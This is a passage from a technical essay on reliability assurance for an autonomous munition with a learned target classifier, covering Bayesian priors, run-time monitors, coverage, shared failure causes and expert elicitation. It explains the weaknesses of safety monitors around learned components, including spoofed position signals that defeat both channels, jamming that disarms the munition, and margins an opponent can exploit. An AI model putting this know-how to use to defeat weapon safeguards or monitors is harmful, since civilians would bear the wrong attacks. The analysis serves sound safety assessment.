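Every munition of this design carries the same monitor, so the product is an average over two cases. In a campaign of 10,000 encounters, a perfect monitor would prevent every wrong attack, while an imperfect one might prevent none of about 100 wrong attacks. The average is 0.1 wrong attacks, but the chance of any at all is at most 0.1%. A munition with a pfd of 1 in 100,000 would have the same average but a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong attack. The useful result for conservative Bayesian inference is therefore a 99.9% prior probability that the munition never attacks wrongly, as long as the monitor's limits cover every wrong attack.

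### Claims multiply, doubts add

In practice the assessor is unsure of both numbers, and the two uncertainties may be related. If A fails a test because its developers misread a requirement, the assessor may start to doubt the monitor too. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a bound that holds however the two beliefs are related.

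In their example, an assessor is 95% confident that pfd_A is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that pnp_B is below 1 in 100. The assessor can then be at least 90% confident that the system pfd is below 1 in 10 million. The two bounds multiply, and the two 5% doubts add up to 10%, as the separate doubts about a proof did.

Under the same beliefs, the average system pfd could be as high as about 1 in 20, because they leave open a 5% chance that A always fails and the monitor is certainly imperfect. If the assessor can also rule out a pfd_A above 1 in 1,000 and a pnp_B above 1 in 10, the bound on the average falls to 1 in 100,000. An assessor who quotes the 90% statement should therefore also say what happens in the other 10% of cases.

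### What the monitor can check

Several of the munition's limits need no learned perception:

- The permitted area is a set of coordinates.
- The time window needs only a clock.
- A no-strike list gives the positions of hospitals, schools and other protected sites.
- The arming logic can require, for example, that the munition has flown a minimum distance from its launcher.

Engineers can write a short program for each of these rules and support a claim of perfection with proofs and evidence about its development.

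A simple monitor generally cannot check whether an object is a valid target. A tractor inside the permitted area, at a permitted time and far from any listed site, passes every check. To recognise it as a tractor, the monitor would need its own classifier, which would rule out the claim that the monitor is perfect. The exception is a task like the earlier one of finding a large warship in empty water, where a simple threshold on the radar return might be enough.

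Let c, the coverage, be the share of A's wrong attacks that would break one of the monitor's limits. The remaining share, 1 − c, gets through even a perfect monitor. The share c gets through only if the monitor is imperfect, so the bound becomes

system pfd ≤ pfd_A × [(1 − c) + c × pnp_B].

The table uses illustrative numbers, with pfd_A at 1 in 100.

| Coverage c | pnp_B = 0.1 | pnp_B = 0.001 | Perfect monitor |
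|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0046 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 90% | 0.0019 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 99% | 0.0011 | 0.00011 | 0.0001 |
| 100% | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0 |

At 60% coverage, making the monitor a hundred times less likely to be imperfect lowers the bound only from 0.0046 to 0.0040. Even with a perfect monitor, the munition's bound is still forty times the required 0.0001. A perfect monitor would need 99% coverage to meet that requirement. Littlewood and Rushby similarly conclude that a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties it monitors.

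The 60% coverage is probably too high, because Channel A's own selection rules should already enforce the same area and time limits. If those rules work, most of the wrong attacks that A still proposes will be misclassifications inside the permitted area, which the monitor cannot detect.

Coverage is also hard to measure, because it depends on observing wrong proposals, which developers try to make rare. If a trial produced 20 wrong proposals and the monitor blocked 12, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Showing 99% coverage with 95% confidence would take 299 wrong proposals, all of them blocked. At one wrong proposal per 100 encounters, collecting them would take about 29,900 encounters, about as many as the classical test of the whole munition requires.

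Retraining can change the monitor's coverage even if the monitor stays the same. In their study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues point out that changing the learned core changes which failures the safety subsystem has to catch. A new classifier might make fewer mistakes near the edge of the area and more in the middle, where the monitor doesn't help.

Geographic limits can also reduce wrong attacks without blocking any, by keeping the munition away from civilians. Suppose the munition attacks 2% of the invalid targets it meets. If half of all objects are invalid targets, its pfd is 1 in 100. In an area where only 1 object in 200 is invalid, its pfd is 1 in 10,000, which just meets the bound. The claim then depends on the commander knowing who is in the area and on nobody else entering it. Each civilian vehicle that enters still faces a 2% chance of attack.

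### Position data, jamming and maps

The bound assumes that no shared cause can make both A and B fail. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for such causes, which include a common sensor or a misunderstood safety requirement. In their example of a two-channel protection system, they set this term at 1 in 100,000, with 1 in 1,000 for pfd_A and 1 in 100 for pnp_B. The total is about 2 in 100,000, and a better monitor would not reduce the half that comes from shared causes.

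The most obvious input shared by A and the monitor is the munition's position. False satellite navigation signals, which can defeat even a proved area rule, would give both a wrong position. Suppose this happens in 1% of encounters and leads to a wrong attack in 5% of those. Shared position errors would then cause wrong attacks in 5 of every 10,000 encounters, five times the required bound.

A second satellite receiver of the same type would not help much, because the same false signals would also give it a wrong position. The monitor needs a different kind of measurement. An inertial navigation unit, for example, estimates position from the munition's own movements and needs no outside signal, although its error grows during the flight. The monitor could block any attack when the satellite and inertial positions differ by more than a set distance. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey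 of safeguards for AI systems that predict their surroundings, recommends partly independent observations so that one corrupted sensor or map does not defeat every layer. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) similarly warns about monitors that share a corrupted state with the system they check.

Independent sensors cannot correct errors in the no-strike list. If a hospital has moved into a school building and nobody has updated the list, both channels will use the wrong coordinates. The monitor can prevent the warhead from arming when the list is more than a day old, but it cannot check whether a recent list is complete.

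### Attacks that the monitor blocks by mistake

A monitor can also block a valid attack. If it compares two positions, for example, an opponent may be able to disarm the munition by jamming its satellite receiver. A wider safety margin around each protected site can also block valid attacks. Adding 200 metres to a 300-metre radius nearly triples the blocked area, and an opponent who learns about the margin can park tanks inside it.

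Littlewood and Rushby give these false alarms their own rate and cost. For missed failures, they consider a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect low enough. If unnecessary interventions are costly, the chance of an imperfection that could cause them might have to be as low as 1 in 1,000,000, unless failure-free tests of the monitor show that such interventions would be rare even if it were imperfect.

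A 1997 incident on an American Airlines Airbus A300 shows how serious a monitor's false alarms can be. The monitoring software treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was in a series of stalls and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of faulty data.

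Efforts to avoid unnecessary alarms can disable a monitor when it is needed. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit was designed to warn of low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms. The munition's developers would make the same mistake if they let a high classifier score override the monitor.

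### Guards around learned components

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that assurance should rest on guards of this kind. Their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), explains that engineers can assure conventional software because they know exactly how it works, but they do not know this about learned components. They should therefore treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while the system runs.

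The 2024 report distinguishes systems with assured guards from systems whose guards are hard to assure. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed area belongs to the first group, because its guard needs only position data and a boundary. If a guard has to perceive its surroundings, it usually needs machine learning, and the system belongs to the second group. By this distinction, the munition has an assured guard against leaving its area, but not against attacking a tractor.

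Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby cite F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft that describes how to keep a complex function within safe limits. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines suggest that a system can reach Level A, the strictest level, with a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor.

The best-known military example is probably the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and briefly takes control if a crash is imminent. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that interfered too often. Like the munition's area rule, the system needs a position and a map but does not have to recognise what is on the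 ground.

### A second learned channel

Since a simple monitor cannot detect misclassified targets, developers could add a second classifier and allow an attack only when both classifiers agree. The 2025 position paper accepts that a guard may need AI for perception, provided that it differs from the main software. The two classifiers should then be trained on different data and preferably use different sensors, such as a camera and a radar.

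In the earlier fog example, the two classifiers together make one wrong attack in 1,000 encounters, a tenth as many as either would make alone. Littlewood and Rushby report that experiments with conventional software also found that diversity brought considerable benefits on average.

It is hard to prove how large the benefit is for a particular pair of classifiers. We cannot claim perfection for either one, so the product bound does not apply. Littlewood and Povyakalo say their results do not cover systems in which both channels are too complex for such a claim, and they give some guidance systems as an example.

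In another paper, Littlewood and Povyakalo let the assessor state a probability that the dependence between two channels is "not worse than independence". Suppose both classifiers have a pfd of 1 in 100 and the assessor is 90% sure that they fail together no more often than independent channels would. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that the classifiers always fail together. The average pfd is then about 1 in 900, compared with 1 in 10,000 if independence were certain, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Two networks trained on the same labelled pictures, or adapted from the same pretrained model, would justify a larger doubt.

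In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the product bound to a second channel that is only quasi-perfect. The extension does not help with a learned monitor. If its developers could show that the monitor fails to block a wrong attack less than once in a million encounters, the monitor alone would meet the munition's required bound. The 2025 position paper sets a lower standard, calling for AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor", but showing even this requires testing the checker separately.

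Requiring both classifiers to agree makes the munition miss more tanks, as with the earlier pairing of an old and a new classifier. If each classifier recognises 90% of tanks, both will recognise between 80% and 90% of them, depending on how often they miss the same ones. The more their errors differ, the more wrong attacks the second classifier prevents, but the more tanks the munition misses.

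## Combining the sources into one prior

An assessor can support a claim with two arguments. Suppose a proof would justify 90% confidence that the munition's guidance software meets its engineering goal, and evidence about the development process would justify 80%. If either argument is sound, the claim is true, so it can be false only if both are unsound. If the arguments fail independently, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the assessor can be 98% confident. If the assessor knows nothing about their dependence, the chance that both are unsound could be as high as 10%, so the assessor can safely claim only the 90% confidence that the proof alone would justify.

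*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the same two rules, multiplying the doubts if the arguments are independent and keeping only the higher confidence if they may overlap. The choice matters most for weak arguments. Two arguments with 49% confidence each give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

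They also ask how sure the assessor is that the arguments differ enough. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence and analysis of the code without running it gives 90%, which combine to give 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the two are diverse and independent, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. That seems too low if the only worry is overlap, because a second argument that overlaps the first doesn't weaken it. For the munition, a 90% chance of independence and a 10% chance of complete overlap would give about 97%, though justifying the 90% is harder than doing this calculation.

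### Shared causes of error

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, doubt that arguments are often independent. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real use, they have reason to suspect the formal specification too, because both mistakes suggest that they misunderstood the problem. In a weapon programme, several arguments can easily share a cause of error:

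- One contractor may write both the specification for the proof and the checklist for the reviews.
- Developers may tune the guidance on a simulator that understates crosswinds, and testers may then use the same simulator to check it.
- If a data set contains no tractors under tarpaulins, neither the training nor the comparison of old and new classifiers will reveal a problem with them.
- The service record, the operational profile and the test plan may all assume that the enemy will use last year's decoys.

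Suppose a shared cause has a 5% chance of defeating both the proof and the process argument, and the remaining doubts about them are independent. Confidence then drops from 98% to about 94%. Adding more arguments that the same cause would defeat could not raise it above 95%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood work through a similar case. A test gives 90% confidence if its assumptions hold, and there is a 10% chance that they do not, so overall confidence is 81%. A second test of the same strength raises this to 89.1% if both sets of assumptions fail together 1% of the time, and to 85.5% if they do so 5% of the time. If they always fail together, the second test adds nothing. A proof and a test with independent assumptions reach 98.1%, but much of that comes from treating the proof as conclusive whenever its assumptions hold.

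Some assumptions are about the future, such as that the enemy will not introduce a new kind of decoy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) expects high confidence to be very hard to reach for basic claims that depend on uncertain future outcomes. It suggests that several diverse arguments might help, but they would help little here if they all made the same assumption about the enemy.

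### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

Keeping the higher of two confidences is safe only if the new evidence does not make the assessor doubt the old evidence. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) shows how this can fail, using a model that combines failure-free tests with a successful proof. The tests rely on an oracle, the procedure that judges whether each result was correct, and the proof relies on the specification. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a wrong oracle passes every test and that any program can pass verification against a wrong specification.

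Often the combination helps. In one example, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt about a bound of 1 in 1,000, and together they leave 4.5%. Independence would have left 1.4%. In another example, with the same bound, the combination does worse than the tests alone:

| Evidence | Confidence in the bound |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 failure-free tests | 99.96% |
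| Both | 96.7% |

This assessor began almost certain that the specification was correct, but thought that a program written to a correct specification had only about a 1% chance of being perfect. The assessor therefore did not expect a proof to succeed, and a wrong specification would explain why one did. After the tests, the assessor put the probability of a wrong specification at 0.04%. The proof raised it to 3.7%. In nearly all of those cases the oracle was wrong too, so the clean tests were no evidence that the program was correct.

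Littlewood and Wright concede that some of these beliefs may be unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would run into the problem. But the problem is easy to imagine for a weapon. If the engineers define every tracked vehicle as a valid target, a proof that the selection rule follows this definition will succeed, and range staff who score by the same definition will record an attack on a tracked excavator as correct. A separate team should therefore decide what counts as a wrong attack.

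Failure-free tests can also lower confidence even when no proof is involved. In another example, 17,921 failure-free tests reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a faulty oracle becomes a more likely explanation for the results. Littlewood and Wright prove that, in their model, failure-free testing never lowers confidence in a claim of perfection.

### Asking experts for a probability

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think expert judgement will inevitably remain important in turning the evidence into a number, since much of the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011).

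Experts who assess very reliable software seldom find out whether they were right. A function with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 gets through 1,000 encounters without a failure 90% of the time, so an expert who called it perfect will usually appear to have judged well. Even good feedback does not always prevent overconfidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists who were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their values for constants such as the speed of light, although independent groups checked each other's work.

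Structured elicitation is designed to reduce such errors. In Roger Cooke's method, experts also answer questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, they give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. The analyst then gives more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, uses discussion instead. Experts read the same file of evidence and make their judgements privately. A facilitator then has them explain their differences and agree on what an impartial observer could reasonably believe after listening to them.

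Both methods would help with the munition, within limits. One of Cooke's questions might be how many errors an earlier classifier made on images the experts had not seen. However, judging error rates near 1% well does not show that an expert can judge rates near 1 in 1,000,000. Giving judgements privately makes it easier for experts to disagree with a senior engineer, but it does not correct a mistake in the file they all read.

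The assessor should not work for the contractor, or for an office whose schedule depends on the answer, because small changes in θ greatly change the amount of testing required. Raising θ from 0.9 to 0.93 cuts the test from 7,550 clean encounters to about 3,600, which saves more than six months on the range. Hardly anyone can tell a 90% belief from a 93% one, so an assessor who knows that testing stopped at 3,600 can settle on 0.93 without feeling dishonest. The assessor should therefore write down θ, the engineering goal and the reasons for both before the first test.

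The assessor should also record when the prior lapses, for example when the contractor retrains the classifier. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, suggest expiry conditions and a named owner for any uncertainty that testing cannot remove. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that test results can satisfy process requirements without supporting claims about behaviour in the field. They study AI agents that pursue goals over many steps and exclude narrow classifiers, but an assessor who borrows evidence from elsewhere also has to explain why it applies to the fielded weapon.

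### How defence testers use earlier data

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, often uses Bayesian methods to combine reliability data from several test phases or from systems built on the same platform. The Stryker family of armoured vehicles is a standard example. According to IDA's *Improving Reliability Estimates*, the operational test data were limited, so analysts also used developmental tests and the similarities between vehicles. In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues say that combining data is useful because tight budgets and higher requirements make it hard to verify reliability in a single test. Their model treats the Stryker variants' failure rates as similar but not identical, so breakdowns of one variant inform the estimate for another.

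*Bayesian Reliability* (Wilson and Fronczyk, 2016), an IDA document, shows how the weight given to old data affects the result. In its hypothetical example, a bomb fails to detonate in 2 of 14 tests, after failing in 3 of 17 earlier tests. The earlier tests were only partly realistic, so Wilson and Fronczyk count them as 7 tests instead of 17. They also try a flat prior and a much worse earlier record with even less weight. The estimated reliability stays between 0.78 and 0.85, so the choice of prior makes little difference.

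For rare wrong attacks, the prior matters far more. Fourteen clean encounters would raise confidence in the munition from 90% to only 90.01%, so they could not correct a mistaken prior. Wilson and Fronczyk advise that a good model should be fairly robust to the choice of prior, and a short test for wrong attacks cannot meet that standard. They also warn that no amount of data can restore a value that the prior gives zero probability. An assessor who rules out any pfd above 1 in 1,000 would still rule it out after ten wrong attacks in a row.

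The consequences of an error also differ. If testers overestimate how often a bomb detonates, the army may have to drop a second one, but if they underestimate how often the munition attacks the wrong object, people may die before anyone notices.

### A conventional guidance function

All the numbers in this example and the next are illustrative. The guidance software receives the coordinates of a target and steers the munition to it. One demand is one attack run, and a failure is a run that hits something other than the target. As before, the required bound is 1 in 10,000 and the engineering goal is 1 in 1,000,000.

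The main evidence is a proof that the steering and abort code follows its specification. The assessor assigns 6% doubt to the specification, 3% to the assumptions about the aircraft and its sensors, 1% to the proof tool and 2% to integration. These add up to 12%, so the proof supports 88% confidence.

The development process provides another argument that the program has no faults. Similar programs averaged two faults before review, and reviewers usually found 90% of them. By the calculation used earlier for verification, the chance that none remain is about 82%.

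The same code has also flown 5,000 attack runs on an older munition without a miss. By itself, this record supports a bound of only about 1 in 1,700. The assessor uses it only to justify the low doubt about the aircraft and its sensors.

The proof and the reviews both rely on the same specification, so they are not independent. If they were, θ would be 0.98 and no further tests would be necessary. Treating the 6% doubt about the specification as shared and the other doubts as independent gives a θ of 0.93, which would require about 3,600 clean attack runs. Because one contractor did all the work, the assessor cannot show that the other doubts are independent, and so chooses a θ of 0.88, which requires about 9,600 clean runs.

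A simulator might complete these in a few nights, since the software takes numbers rather than pictures as input. It should be a different simulator from the one the developers used to tune the code, and real flights should confirm that it models wind and sensor errors correctly.

### A learned classifier

For the munition's classifier, the assessor starts with more kinds of evidence but can use little of it.

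| Evidence | Effect on θ |
|---|---|
| Ten years of service by a radar-guided predecessor | None, because the record contains no demands on this classifier |
| Careful records of how developers collected and labelled images | None directly, because nobody knows how many classifiers developed this way meet the goal |
| Proofs that labels stay stable around 10,000 images | None, because a wrong label can also be stable |
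| 5,000 clean encounters by the previous version | Slight, because they support only 1 in 1,700 and retraining may have added errors |
| A separate team's failure to deceive it with 40 decoys | Slight, because this rules out only failure rates above about 7% for such decoys |

The assessor sets θ at 0.2, which is mostly a guess, and the evidence could not rule out 0.05 or 0.4. At 0.2, the munition needs about 43,700 clean encounters, or six years at 20 a day. That is longer than the classical test of 30,000 encounters, which does not give a probability that the classifier meets the bound.

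The table shows what happens if θ should have been different.

| θ | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Confidence after 9,600 | Confidence after 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 3,600 | 97% | 99.6% |
| 0.88 | 9,600 | 95% | 99.3% |
| 0.8 | 15,700 | 91% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 29,700 | 72% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 43,700 | 39% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 51,900 | 22% | 68% |

If the assessor of the guidance software was somewhat too optimistic and θ should have been 0.8, the planned test still gives 91% confidence. The same test would give 39% confidence in the classifier. A contractor who persuaded the assessor to use 0.88 for the classifier would shorten the test by about 34,000 encounters, and a clean result would not reveal the mistake.

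The munition needs both functions to work. If each passes its own test, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that together they cause a wrong attack in no more than 2 in 10,000 encounters. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, the developers would have to divide that limit between the two functions, and each would need a stricter bound and a longer test.

### Refusing to give a number

Some engineers would reject the whole exercise. Daniels and Tudor quote the aviation standard, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics because "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". A θ of 0.2 for the classifier illustrates this concern, because it looks like a measurement but is mostly a guess. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers worried about seals in cold weather but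 managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

Stating a probability in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. An official who refuses to state a prior still acts on one. If the official fields the munition after a competition with 300 clean encounters and claims 95% confidence, the same formula implies a θ of almost 0.95 before the competition. If the earlier evidence supports a θ of only 0.2, the competition raises confidence to about 21%.

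The assessor can reasonably state a θ for the guidance software, because critics can examine each doubt and propose a different value. For the classifier, the assessor could tell the official which θ the decision requires instead of choosing one. The official would then have to explain what evidence justifies a 95% belief that the classifier makes no more than one wrong attack in a million encounters.
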